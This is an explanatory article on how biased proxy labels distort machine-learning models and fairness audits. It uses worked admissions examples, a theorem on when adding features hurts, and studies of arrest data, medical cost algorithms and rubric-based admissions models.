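The trained model alone isn't enough to tell whether a gap in its predictions comes from biased ratings or a real difference between applicants. Two companies could have identical résumés and ratings on file, with women rated half a star below men who list the same skills. One company's managers took off the half star for no good reason, while the other's ratings are accurate because its male applicants had more experience with a system that the résumés don't mention. Since the training data are the same, so are the models, and an audit will find the same penalty in both.

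Telling the two causes apart requires information from outside the training data. The company could add the missing qualification to the features and retrain, as Isley and colleagues did with their extra features. If the penalty disappears, a missing feature is the more likely cause. If it remains, the labels may be biased, or the model may still lack something relevant. To test the labels directly, the company could also ask new raters to score the old applications without knowing the applicants' gender. Dastin doesn't report what label Amazon used, so an outsider can't tell whose judgments to check.

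## Why can a model fit the proxy better and the truth worse?

When labels are biased, adding a feature can bring a model's predictions closer to the recorded labels and further from the true ones. Developers often assume that more data can only help, since a model can ignore a useless feature. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that this assumption can fail when a model learns from a proxy label.

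The failure is hard to notice because the applications a college sets aside for testing also have biased labels, so testing on them can favour the worse model.

### An admissions example

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues use arrests and neighbourhoods to explain the problem, but it can also arise in admissions. In an invented example, the rating of an applicant's letters equals the applicant's true score, except that recommenders at one famous college inflate their students' ratings by one point. Admissions officers then add three points for the college's name. Its graduates are no better or worse than other applicants.

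Suppose that a group of applicants all have letters rated 14, and that half of them went to the famous college.

| | Famous college | Other colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Letter rating | 14 | 14 |
| True score | 13 | 14 |
| Officers' score (the proxy label) | 16 | 14 |
| Prediction from the letters and the college | 16 | 14 |
| Prediction from the letters alone | 15 | 15 |

The model that uses the college matches the officers' scores exactly, while the model that uses only the letters is always off by one point. Against the true scores, the first model is wrong by three points for half the applicants and right for the rest, which gives a mean squared error of 4.5. The second is wrong by two points for half and one point for the rest, which gives 2.5. The first model also ranks the weaker applicants higher.

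The letter rating is a collider, like admission in the interview example, because both ability and the college affect it. Among applicants with equally good letters, those who had the college's help must have had less ability. The officers gave these same applicants higher scores, so a model trained on those scores gives the college a positive weight even though its relation to the true score is negative.

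### When to drop a feature

Theorem 1 in the paper compares two models trained on the proxy label Y'. One uses a set of features X, and the other uses X and an extra feature F. Both are ideal models, which predict the average proxy label of all applicants with the same features. The theorem gives the difference between their mean squared errors against the true label Y:

error with F − error without F = G − 2C

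- G is the amount by which F reduces the mean squared error against the proxy. Formally, it is the average of Var(Y' | X) minus the average of Var(Y' | X, F).
- C is the average covariance between the fuller model's prediction and Y among applicants with the same X.

In the example, G is 1, because using the college reduces the error against the proxy from 1 to 0. C is −0.5, because when a prediction is one point above the average prediction, the true score is half a point below the average true score, and vice versa. The difference is 1 − 2 × (−0.5) = 2, which matches 4.5 − 2.5.

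The proof takes three steps.

1. The mean squared error of any prediction P is the average of Y², plus the average of P², minus twice the average of P × Y. The first term is the same for both models and cancels.
2. The fuller model's predictions vary more, because it distinguishes between applicants with the same X. This raises the average of P² by G, since any variation in Y' that an ideal model captures no longer counts as error.
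3. The smaller model's prediction is the average of the fuller model's predictions for applicants with the same X. Switching to the fuller model therefore changes the average of P × Y by C.

Giving an ideal model more information never worsens its fit to the proxy, so G can't be negative. So if C is zero or negative, any feature that improves the fit to the proxy increases the error against the truth.

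Corollary 1 turns this into a rule for a single feature, F. Suppose the fuller model's prediction is some function of X plus c × F. The weight c has the same sign as the covariance between F and the proxy, given X, and C equals c times the covariance between F and the true label, given X. If those two covariances have opposite signs, C is negative, so leaving F out gives better predictions of the true label. Leaving F out also gives better predictions if the second covariance is zero.

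In this linear case, the theorem also implies that dropping F helps whenever its covariance with the truth is less than half its covariance with the proxy, because G equals c times the covariance between F and the proxy. In the example, the officers score graduates of the famous college two points higher. Even if those graduates were really half a point better than others with the same letters, a model would do better without the college, but including it would help if they were a point and a half better.

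None of this applies when the proxy differs from the truth only by random error that is independent of all the features. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that more information can't hurt an ideal model in that case. The model with more features predicts the average true label, plus a constant if the errors don't average to zero, and the extra features make the true label easier to predict.

### Arrests

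In the paper's main example, the true label is a person's future criminal behaviour and the proxy is their future arrests. Heavier policing leads to more arrests for the same behaviour, so among people with equally long arrest records, those from heavily policed neighbourhoods have probably committed fewer offences but are more likely to be arrested again.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues first describe this with linear equations in which every quantity has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They set three values to 0.4: the effect of neighbourhood on arrests, the effect of behaviour on arrests, and the covariance between past and future behaviour. If neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, the equations imply these root-mean-square errors:

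| Predicted from | Error against arrests (proxy) | Error against behaviour (truth) |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 0.975 | 0.989 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.914 | 1.068 |

Predicting the average for everyone would give an error of 1, so the model that uses neighbourhood predicts behaviour worse than a model with no information.

Neighbourhood becomes more useful as its effect on behaviour grows. With these settings, the two covariances have opposite signs only when that effect is below about 0.09, but dropping neighbourhood reduces the error whenever the effect is below about 0.38.

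The researchers then used records of 25,918 felony cases in a large American county from 2013 to 2019. The records included later arrests but not undetected crimes, so they simulated the true label with this formula:

log-odds of reoffending = −1 − age ÷ 100 + past arrests ÷ 2 + ρ × high-policing area

The last variable is 1 if the arrest took place in a police district with disproportionately many arrests, and 0 otherwise. A 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43% chance of reoffending outside such a district. If ρ is −1, the chance for the same person inside such a district is 21%.

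Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict real arrests, one using age and past arrests and the other also using the area. The simpler model was better at identifying simulated reoffenders when ρ was negative, and the fuller model was better when ρ was sufficiently positive. The simulation can't show which value of ρ is realistic, so whether to include the area depends on other evidence about crime and policing.

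### Patients

The researchers also used proxy and true labels based on real patient records. Obermeyer and colleagues had released the data from their study of a medical algorithm that predicted spending as a stand-in for need. The values are synthetic to protect patients' privacy, but they approximate the patterns in the original records.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict each patient's future medical costs. The fuller model used 150 features covering demographics, current health and past costs. The simpler one used only the 128 that described current health. They then simulated a care program that enrolled the patients with the highest predictions, and counted how many of them had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The simpler model selected more of these patients, and more Black patients, at every program size they tested, up to about 20,000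 places.

This is better evidence than the arrest simulation because the researchers didn't invent the true label. But they removed demographics and past costs together, so the result doesn't show which of the two caused the harm. Their measure of need may also favour the simpler model. Chronic diseases usually last, so current health naturally predicts next year's count, and patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed diseases.

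A college can calculate how a feature relates to its proxy label, but usually not how the feature relates to the true label. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true label for a small sample, which could be too small to train a model but still large enough to compare sets of features. For instance, a college could pay for careful new evaluations of 200 old applications. If even that is impossible, they recommend simulating the true label under a range of assumptions and being wary of features with no direct connection to the outcome.

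### The same pattern in the admissions experiment

Isley and colleagues argue that the theorem shows the value of removing features but gives no practical method for choosing them. They propose keeping only the features that admissions staff consider relevant, which they call rubric features. They used these features in the experiment in which they raised men's scores by an average of b points and lowered women's by the same amount.

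Three models were trained on the biased scores. One used text embeddings, one used rubric features, and the third used both. The two models with embeddings had lower error against the biased scores, but the model with only rubric features had the lowest error against the officers' original scores.

Suppose the officers base their scores only on what the rubric covers. Then, among applicants with the same rubric features, the embeddings are unrelated to the true score, so C is zero. By the theorem, error against the truth therefore rises by as much as error against the proxy falls. The embeddings do reveal gender, which helps predict the biased scores.

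An idealised calculation shows how large the effect could be. Assume that half of the applicants are women, that the rubric features reveal nothing about gender, and that predictions of the true score from the rubric have a typical error of 2 points. With b at 2, the root-mean-square errors would be:

| Features | Error against biased scores | Error against true scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric features | 3.0 | 2.0 |
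| Rubric features and gender | 2.2 | 2.8 |

A college that could see only the first column would choose the second model.

Isley and colleagues found that the measured gap in mean squared error between the rubric model and the model with both kinds of features agreed with the theorem's prediction. But part of the rubric model's advantage may come from overfitting in the other model. The theorem is about ideal models, while the real ones were trained on only 1,112 applicants, and the model with both kinds of features had well over 1,000 inputs. A model with that many inputs and so few applicants can fit coincidences in the data, which raises its error even when the labels are fair. In repeats with two other types of model, the rubric models were competitive even at predicting the biased scores when the added bias was small, and became less competitive as the bias grew.

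Goel co-wrote both papers, but independent work also suggests that label bias is more harmful when features reveal group membership. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) relabelled some of the disadvantaged group's positive cases as negative in seven datasets, leaving the test labels unaltered. They also varied how well the features revealed each person's group, by adding a revealing feature or removing the most revealing ones. Biased labels combined with revealing features could do far more damage than a shortage of data about the disadvantaged group, which gets more attention in fairness research.

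### Removing gender from the embeddings

Isley and colleagues compared rubric features with three established ways of limiting what a model can learn about gender. The first, orthogonalization, adjusts the embeddings so that each number in them is uncorrelated with gender. One simple way is to subtract the women's average from each woman's embedding and the men's average from each man's. A linear regression can then no longer separate men from women using the embeddings, so it can't learn an error that depends only on gender.

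The adjustment also removes real differences. If the adjusted features are fully independent of gender, the share of women among those admitted must equal their share of the applicants. In the invented pool described earlier, more women than men had public service experience, so women's true scores averaged 13.2 and men's 12.4. After the adjustment, both groups would have the same average prediction, and some women would lose their places to less qualified men.

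The orthogonalized models admitted lower-scoring classes than the rubric models, probably for this reason. They also still showed moderate bias in the correspondence audit, because a feature can be uncorrelated with gender among real applicants and still change when someone swaps the pronouns in a file. Isley and colleagues add that orthogonalization might count as illegal gender balancing.

### Redacting the documents

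Redaction removes signals of gender from the documents before a language model turns them into embeddings. Isley and colleagues replaced "he" and "she" with "they", the applicant's name with a placeholder, and other words that revealed gender with neutral terms.

Redacting gender signals guarantees a perfect result in a correspondence audit that swaps the same signals, because the male and female versions of a file become identical and get the same score. But models could still predict gender from the redacted documents with an AUC of 81.3% ± 2.6%, compared with 99.6% for the originals. The rest of the text still held clues to gender, as it did in the residency letters.

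Label bias can still reach the predictions through those clues. Suppose a model's estimated probability that an applicant is male averages 0.65 for men and 0.35 for women. If b is 1, the formula from the previous section implies that the model would add 2 × (0.65 − 0.35), or 0.6 points, to the gap between men and women. The audit result would still be zero. Passing the audit is therefore no evidence that a redacted model is free of label bias.

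### Averaging over both genders

Marginalization keeps the original embeddings but scores each applicant twice, once with a male version of the file and once with a female version. The final score is a weighted average:

score = w × score of the male version + (1 − w) × score of the female version

If the two versions score 14.9 and 13.1 and the weights are equal, the applicant gets 14.0. Everyone's score is an average over both genders, so the audit bias is again zero by design.

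Marginalization works well if the gap between the two versions comes only from biased labels, but it does harm if the model was using gender to make up for a missing feature. In the public service example, marginalization with equal weights gives everyone a score of 12.8, which is on average 0.4 points too low for women and 0.4 too high for men.

Isley and colleagues think this is what happened in their experiment, where marginalization removed the embedding model's slight baseline advantage for women. The resulting models generally did better than the other established methods, but they admitted substantially fewer women and a much less academically prepared class than the rubric models did.

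### Rubric features

The rubric is built from scratch using only information that the admissions staff can justify, while the other three methods start with everything in the file and try to remove gender. Isley and colleagues began with the guide that officers use to score applicants and listed the information it refers to in each kind of document. They had a language model extract this information, compared the resulting predictions with the officers' judgments, and looked for missing features where the two differed greatly. After several rounds, they had 396 features.

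| Source | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 335 | Majors, honours, grades in microeconomics or calculus |
| Letters | 39 | Strength of endorsement, mentions of relevant technical skills |
| Essays | 14 | Grammar, clarity, response to the prompt |
| Résumés | 8 | Years in each sector, seniority |

Models could predict gender from the rubric features with an AUC of only 61.7% ± 3.6%, where 50% would be guessing. The audit bias stayed close to zero at every level of b. The rubric models also admitted the classes with the most even gender balance and the highest original scores. The rubric models were competitive but not always the best when judged by applicants' earlier grades and GRE scores.

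Audit bias may not be zero here, because a language model might rate the same letter differently when it describes a woman. So Isley and colleagues extracted the features again from the male and female versions of the essays, résumés and letters. Most features barely changed on average, although some shifted detectably.

They also trained models on random subsets of the rubric model's 811 inputs, which included structured data and markers for missing information. Audit bias was near zero even with 81 inputs, but the quality of the admitted class rose as they added more. So a model may pass the audit with a short list of relevant features, even though it needs a thorough list to choose good students.

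### How strong is the case for rubric features?

The rubric's accuracy results partly from the study's design. Isley and colleagues took the officers' scores as the truth and developed the rubric from the officers' scoring guide, with their help. A model based on those criteria should be good at reproducing the officers' scores. If the officers overvalue something, such as polished essays, the rubric model will appear more accurate for overvaluing it too.

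Isley and colleagues describe the scores as a fixed reference point for comparing methods. They also repeated the experiment with first-year grades, which the officers don't assign, and the rubric models again did better than the embedding models. The original comparison is still useful to a college that wants to recover its officers' judgment without an added bias. It is weaker evidence that rubric features predict who would be a good student.

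The artificial bias also gives the rubric models an advantage, because it depends only on gender, which the rubric leaves out. A more realistic error might involve something the rubric includes, so Isley and colleagues tried labels that rewarded applicants with majors in business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric models still had almost no audit bias and admitted more women than the embedding models. But as the reward grew, the rubric models admitted classes with lower original scores, which eventually fell below those of the embedding models' classes.

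The rubric couldn't prevent this because it lists applicants' majors. The researchers also exempted those three majors from the penalty on large weights, which let the models learn the reward in full and made the test harder for the rubric. Under Corollary 1, a model should drop a major that raises the proxy but has no relation to the true score once the other features are known. Admissions staff might reasonably keep a major such as economics because it is relevant to public policy. People who choose a rubric's features have to judge how each one relates to the true label, and they can be wrong.

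Biased labels can also distort the weight of a legitimate feature. If officers underrate women and more women than men have done public service, a model may give public service too little weight. Isley and colleagues accept that a rubric can't rule this out, but argue that it limits the problem by restricting the model to meaningful factors. They add that colleges disagree about how much a quality such as leadership should count, which makes it hard to decide whether a given weight is unfair.

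The evidence also comes from one master's program and one set of language models. Isley and colleagues reply that their formula for audit bias doesn't depend on the setting. They expect similar results wherever experts can state their criteria clearly, though they say this needs testing. The formula probably does apply elsewhere, but the rubric may not work as well, because this program already had a detailed scoring guide and its staff gave the researchers a lot of time. A college whose officers rely on a general impression would have more trouble writing a rubric and be more likely to leave out something important.

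A college that wants to keep all its features can instead try to model the errors in its labels, as *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) proposes. Others have reweighted the training data or changed how a model counts its mistakes. Isley and colleagues object that such corrections rely on strong assumptions about how the bias entered the labels. Using rubric features requires no formula for the error, but staff must be able to tell which information is relevant, and they may be the same people whose scores are in doubt.

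## How does the choice of label change what an audit reports?

A college has to choose a label to audit its admissions model, and the same decisions can look fair or unfair depending on that choice.

In this invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 are truly qualified. The model admits 400 qualified applicants from A and 300 from B, plus 50 unqualified applicants from each group. The true positive rates are 80% for A and 60% for B, a gap of 20 percentage points.

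The auditor doesn't know who is truly qualified, so they use the officers' scores. The officers judged everyone in A correctly, but they labelled 100 of B's qualified applicants unqualified. The last two columns show what the auditor would find if the model had rejected all 100, and if it had admitted all 100.

| Rate | A | B, true labels | B, officers underrated 100 rejected applicants | B, officers underrated 100 admitted applicants |
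|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 400 of 500 (80%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 300 of 400 (75%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| False positive rate | 50 of 500 (10%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | 50 of 600 (8.3%) | 150 of 600 (25%) |
| Positive predictive value | 400 of 450 (88.9%) | 300 of 350 (85.7%) | 300 of 350 (85.7%) | 200 of 350 (57.1%) |
| Selection rate | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 350 of 1,000 (35%) | 350 of 1,000 (35%) | 350 of 1,000 (35%) |

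If the model rejected the 100 underrated applicants, the gap in true positive rates appears to be only 5 points, because the auditor no longer counts those rejections as mistakes. If the label underrated another 25 rejected applicants, the audit would show no gap. If the model admitted the 100, the gap appears to be 30 points, because the auditor no longer counts those admissions as correct.

The other rates can be just as misleading. The model admits unqualified applicants at the same rate in both groups, but B's false positive rate could appear to be 25%, compared with 10% for A. Positive predictive value depends only on the labels of admitted applicants, so label errors among rejected applicants don't affect it. Errors among admitted applicants cut B's positive predictive value from 86% to 57%. An auditor who saw this might conclude that the model favours B by admitting weak candidates,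 but the true positive rate calculated from the same labels would suggest the opposite.

The general formula for this kind of error is:

measured true positive rate = (qualified applicants admitted − underrated applicants admitted) ÷ (all qualified applicants − all underrated applicants)

The measured rate is too high if the model admits underrated applicants less often than the group's qualified applicants overall, and too low if it admits them more often. For B, the measured rate is correct only if the model admitted exactly 60 of the 100 underrated applicants. So an auditor who knows only that the officers underrated 100 people in B can't tell whether the measured rate is too high or too low.

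### Errors unrelated to the model's decisions

If the officers had underrated 100 of B's qualified applicants at random, the model would have admitted about 60 of them, and the true positive rate would still be correct. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) prove a more general version of this in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*. They consider a firm that accepts everyone above a cutoff score and sets the cutoffs for two groups so that some rate is equal between them in its biased data. They then determine whether that rate would still be equal under the correct labels.

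Whether an audit's finding of equal rates holds after the labels are corrected depends on how the labels were wrong. Suppose earlier decision-makers labelled a fixed share of the disadvantaged group's qualified people as unqualified, at every score. After correction, equal true positive rates remain equal, but equal false positive rates don't. If the decision-makers instead labelled a fixed share of the advantaged group's unqualified people as qualified, at every score, equal false positive rates remain equal and equal true positive rates generally don't. Equal selection rates remain equal in both cases.

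The worked example follows the same pattern:

| Random error | True positive rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of B's qualified applicants labelled unqualified | 240 of 400 (60%) | 110 of 600 (18.3%) | 240 of 350 (68.6%) | 35% |
| 100 of A's unqualified applicants labelled qualified | 410 of 600 (68.3%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 410 of 450 (91.1%) | 45% |

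The second error shrinks the gap in true positive rates from 20 points to about 8, even though every label in group B is correct. The model had rightly rejected most of the 100 overrated applicants in A, and the auditor now counts those rejections as mistakes.

Liao and Naghizadeh's experiments on credit and income data mostly agreed with their proofs. One exception was a German credit dataset, where true positive rates stayed equal even when they relabelled unqualified people over 30 as qualified. That group made up only 15% of the dataset, and the true positive rates were already high, so the false labels could not change them much.

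These results assume the errors are equally common at every score. Officers are probably more likely to misjudge borderline applicants than outstanding ones. If they mostly underrate people near the cutoff, whom the model also tends to reject, the group's measured true positive rate will be too high.

### Auditing with the training label

The most convenient label for an audit is often the one the developers used to train the model. This is a bad choice. If the label is admissions officers' scores, the model learns to reject the kinds of applicants the officers underrated, and an audit that uses the same scores counts those rejections as correct.

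In an extreme case, the officers recognise 400 of the 500 qualified applicants in A and 300 of the 500 in B, and label everyone else unqualified. A model that reproduces their labels perfectly will admit only the applicants they recognised. Judged by the officers' labels, it has a true positive rate of 100%, a false positive rate of 0% and a positive predictive value of 100% in both groups. Judged by whether applicants are actually qualified, its true positive rates are 80% in A and 60% in B. An audit using the officers' labels would show a difference only in the selection rates, which are 40% in A and 30% in B.

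No real model copies its labels this well, but the program at St George's matched the panel's gradings closely enough that an audit based on them would probably have missed most of the discrimination. Many popular fairness measures have the same problem because they treat the recorded labels as the truth, as Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fairness On The Ground*, a paper on Facebook's systems. They add that papers on these measures often acknowledge that labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias.

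An experiment with photographs of faces shows both directions of error in one model. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) trained models to outline a region of each image. The labels were outlines of the correct region, but the researchers shrank them for some of the women and none of the men. They measured accuracy as the area shared by the model's outline and the label, divided by the total area the two covered.

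| Share of women's labels changed | Gap measured with the biased labels | Gap measured with the correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |

An auditor with only the biased labels would have seen a slight improvement while the real gap tripled. Parikh and colleagues call this the "biased ruler effect". A likely explanation is that when half of the labels were wrong, the model still drew fairly good outlines for women, and the audit scored it lower because those outlines differed from the bad labels. When three-quarters were wrong, the model had learned to draw the outlines too small, so they matched the bad labels more often and the audit missed much of the harm.

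A label from a different source avoids the training label's errors but can have its own. For instance, if women get less tutoring after they enrol, an audit based on first-year grades will understate the model's positive predictive value for women. The auditor might then conclude that the model was too generous to women.

### Health costs and health needs

A widely used medical algorithm that predicted spending as a proxy for need looked almost unbiased under one label and clearly biased under another. Health systems used it to choose patients for programs that give extra help to people with complex needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the program, and doctors considered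 those above the 55th.

The algorithm didn't use race as an input. The researchers checked its calibration by comparing the later outcomes of Black and White patients who had the same score. This is similar to comparing positive predictive values, but it uses the whole range of scores instead of a single cutoff.

| Outcome and range of scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
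| Average cost, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this difference to barriers such as transport and childcare, how much patients trust doctors, and how doctors treat them.

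A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits, so doctors may have missed more of their illnesses, in which case the count would understate the disparity. The researchers also compared test results, which depend less on a doctor's judgment. At the same risk score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

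There was some reason to predict costs, since one aim of the program was to save money, and other developers, including non-profit hospitals and government agencies, also predicted them. If saving money were the only aim, cost would be the true label and the first audit would be the right one. But Obermeyer and colleagues report that such programs don't reduce costs overall and work mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put patients in hospital. A measure of health is the better label for that purpose.

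The researchers then trained their own models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% selected by the model that predicted total costs, compared with 26.7% for the model that predicted chronic conditions. The models were otherwise similar. Each predicted the other's outcome reasonably well, and their largest difference in performance was in the share of all spending their top groups accounted for, which was 16.5% for the cost model and 12.1% for the health model. A developer who looked only at accuracy could easily have treated the choice of label as a technical detail.

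The study's best-known figure, 46.5%, comes from a different calculation. Obermeyer and colleagues started with the patients the original algorithm scored in the top 3%. They replaced healthier White patients just inside the group with sicker Black patients just outside it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of the group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The calculation used patients' race and their illnesses during the year the algorithm was trying to predict, so it is better evidence of how large the disparity was than of what a new label could achieve.

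Doctors' review corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled in the program, 19.2% were Black, compared with an expected 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. If doctors had chosen the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score, the share would have been 26.9%.

The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted costs with predicted health, which reduced the bias.

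### Biased labels and features that reveal the group

The medical study compared two labels that health systems had on record. Ceccon and colleagues instead measured how the damage grew as they relabelled more of the disadvantaged group's positive cases as negative. They calculated the gap in true positive rates with the original labels, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

The table orders the datasets by how well a model could predict people's group from the other features. The gaps are in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

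| Outcome and groups compared | AUC for predicting group | Gap with original labels | Gap with 20% of positives relabelled | Gap with all positives relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest disease, women and men | 1.00 | 1 | 9 | 48 |
| High income, unmarried and married people | 0.99 | 36 | 43 | 63 |
| Low violent crime, communities by race | 0.98 | 33 | 39 | 67 |
| High income, women and men | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 55 |
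| Skin tumours, dark and light skin | 0.89 | 9 | 16 | 28 |
| Good credit, people up to 25 and over 25 | 0.79 | 7 | 10 | 25 |
| No reoffending, Black and white defendants | 0.69 | 17 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment, other races and white people | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

The biased labels raised the gap by 27 to 47 points where the features revealed the group almost perfectly. In the two datasets whose features revealed it least, even relabelling every positive case made no statistically significant difference. This fits Isley and colleagues' formula for audit bias, in which label bias matters more when a model can identify the group.

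The comparison between the datasets isn't conclusive because they differ in many other ways. But when Ceccon and colleagues removed the most revealing features from the income and employment data, the gap also grew less with each increase in label bias. This is stronger evidence because the people and the outcome stayed the same.

In the credit, reoffending and employment data, the biased labels also lowered the advantaged group's true positive rate. As in the mammogram experiment, an auditor who looked only at the gap between groups would underestimate the harm.

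An auditor using the relabelled data cannot calculate a true positive rate for the disadvantaged group when every positive case in it has become negative, because nobody in that group then counts as qualified. Ceccon and colleagues propose a warning sign that an auditor can calculate from the biased data alone. It measures how much better a model separates positive from negative cases when the positives come from the advantaged group, both within each group and across groups. This difference grew with label bias in nearly every dataset, though barely in the reoffending data.

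The measure has no threshold for when a difference is too large, and a large difference can have an innocent explanation, such as an outcome that really is harder to predict for one group.

Their results also led them to recommend using scarce, well-labelled data about disadvantaged groups for evaluation first and training second. In six of the eight comparisons where 20% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels were wrong, leaving the group out of the training data gave a smaller gap than including it. Most of these differences were smaller than the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence for leaving a group out. But they suggest that adding more people with biased labels does not reliably make a model fairer.

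### Selection rates

In the worked example, the selection rates stay at 45% and 35% whatever the officers write, but those rates don't show whether the model treats qualified applicants equally.

Suppose only 350 of B's applicants were truly qualified, instead of 500, and the model made the same decisions. It would have admitted 300 of the 350, a true positive rate of 86%, compared with 80% for A. The selection rates would still be 45% and 35%, but A's qualified applicants would now have the lower chance of admission. To tell these situations apart, the auditor needs to know how many people in each group are qualified, which requires a label.

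Although a model's selection rates don't depend on the label an audit uses, they can depend on the labels used to train the model. Ceccon and colleagues found that biased training labels widened gaps in selection rates as well as in true positive rates.

Requiring equal selection rates doesn't undo the effects of label bias either. In Liao and Naghizadeh's model, a firm that underrates the disadvantaged group and keeps selection rates equal raises its cutoff for both groups, so it turns away qualified people from each. When few people in the disadvantaged group are qualified, a small amount of label bias moves that group's cutoff further under equal selection rates than under equal true positive rates.

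A fairness requirement can still prevent the worse outcome of a firm excluding a group entirely. In one simulation with American credit scores, a firm with no fairness requirement stopped accepting any Black applicants at fairly low levels of label bias. Every fairness requirement tested prevented this.

### What a correspondence audit leaves out

A correspondence audit doesn't need a label either, but a model that has learned a serious error can still pass the audit. When Isley and colleagues used labels that favoured business, economics and engineering majors, the rubric models passed even though the classes they admitted got worse.

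The audit could not have detected this error, because the male and female versions of a file listed the same major. The researchers had not changed the transcripts, since the copies they used contained no names or explicit references to gender.

An error like this could produce the whole gap in the worked example. Suppose that 300 of A's 500 qualified applicants have one of the favoured majors, but only 100 of B's do. The model admits every qualified applicant with a favoured major and half of the other qualified applicants:

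| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants with a favoured major, all admitted | 300 | 100 |
| Other qualified applicants, half admitted | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |
| Total qualified applicants admitted | 400 of 500 (80%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |

An applicant with the same file would have the same chance of admission in either group, so a correspondence audit would find no bias. But qualified applicants from group B are 20 percentage points less likely to get in than the other group's, because of a preference for certain majors that is unrelated to their qualifications.

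In American discrimination law, treating someone differently because of their group is called disparate treatment. A rule that doesn't mention the group but puts its members at an unjustified disadvantage can have a disparate impact. Isley and colleagues explain that correspondence audits typically test for disparate treatment, and that rubric features protect well against disparate treatment but less well against disparate impact. To decide whether the preference for certain majors is unjustified, the college needs to know whether students with those majors do better than others, and it can't learn that from scores that contain the preference.

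## Does the finding hold when the label is changed or checked?

An auditor who doubts a label can repeat the audit with a different label, add a known error to the original and see how the results change, or pay for careful new scores on a random sample of applications. New scores cost the most, but they are the only direct check on the labels the college used.

### Changing the training label, the audit label or both

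Developers train the model on a label, and the auditor uses the same label or another to decide who was qualified. Suppose a college has admissions officers' scores and first-year grades, with grades imputed for applicants who didn't enrol. This table uses invented figures to show the true positive rate for men minus the rate for women, in percentage points.

| | Audited with officers' scores | Audited with grades |
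|---|---|---|
| Model trained on officers' scores | 2 | 12 |
| Model trained on grades | 9 | 3 |

The college uses the model in the top row. Changing only the audit label raises the gap from 2 to 12 points without changing any decisions, so the reassuring first result depended on the officers' scores. Changing only the training label produces a different model, which cuts the gap from 12 points to 3 when the auditor uses grades, so the college's choice of training label affects whom it admits.

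An auditor who changes the training label and the evaluation label together would see the gap go from 2 to 3 and might conclude that the finding is robust. But each model looks good mainly because the auditor judged it by the label it was trained on. Obermeyer and colleagues avoided this problem in their medical study by judging the existing algorithm with a second label before they trained any new models.

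Changing the audit label takes little work if the college has another label on file. Retraining the model also requires the developers' data and code, which an outside auditor may not be able to get.

### Five labels in the GRE study

Gaebler and colleagues studied how much GRE scores improve an admitted class, not whether a model is biased, but they also tested their answer by repeating the analysis with different labels, five in all. These results use the full application and a 20% admission rate.

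| Label | Gain from using the GRE | 95% confidence interval | Decisions that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-semester quantitative average | 0.028 grade points | 0.017 to 0.040 | 9.5% |
| First-year quantitative average | 0.022 grade points | 0.010 to 0.033 | 8.9% |
| Overall average | 0.007 grade points | 0.001 to 0.013 | 7.0% |
| Course passage | 0.6 percentage points | −0.4 to 1.6 | 8.4% |
| Holistic score | 0.179 points | 0.103 to 0.255 | 7.8% |

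The gain is small under every label, although it is four times as large for first-semester grades as for the overall average. A large gain in course passage was hardly possible, since about 97% of students were expected to pass with or without the GRE.

The researchers also varied which applicants they included. The share of decisions that differed was 9.5% among all applicants, 10.2% among those with at least a 10% chance of enrolling, and 10.6% among enrolled students. Replacing their decision-tree models with a penalised linear regression had a larger effect, cutting the share from 9.5% to 3.8%. An auditor who changes the label and the type of model at the same time could easily mistake an effect of the model for an effect of the label.

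Most of these repetitions changed the training label and the evaluation label together. In one exception, Gaebler and colleagues had the models choose a class by holistic score and also calculated the class's average grade. Adding the GRE raised that average by 0.031 points, so the gain was still small when they judged the class by something other than the label used to select it.

### Why agreement can prove little

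All five labels come wholly or partly from course grades. If women got less tutoring than men and earned lower grades as a result, every label in the table would probably understate their ability. The gap between two groups in any label has three parts:

gap in a label = true gap + error shared by all the labels + error in that label alone

Comparing two labels reveals only how their errors differ. Suppose men and women are equally able, but an error common to both labels favours men by 0.5 points. A separate error in the first label adds 0.1 in men's favour, and one in the second takes 0.1 away. The measured gaps are then 0.6 and 0.4, and the similar results appear to confirm a gap although the true gap is zero.

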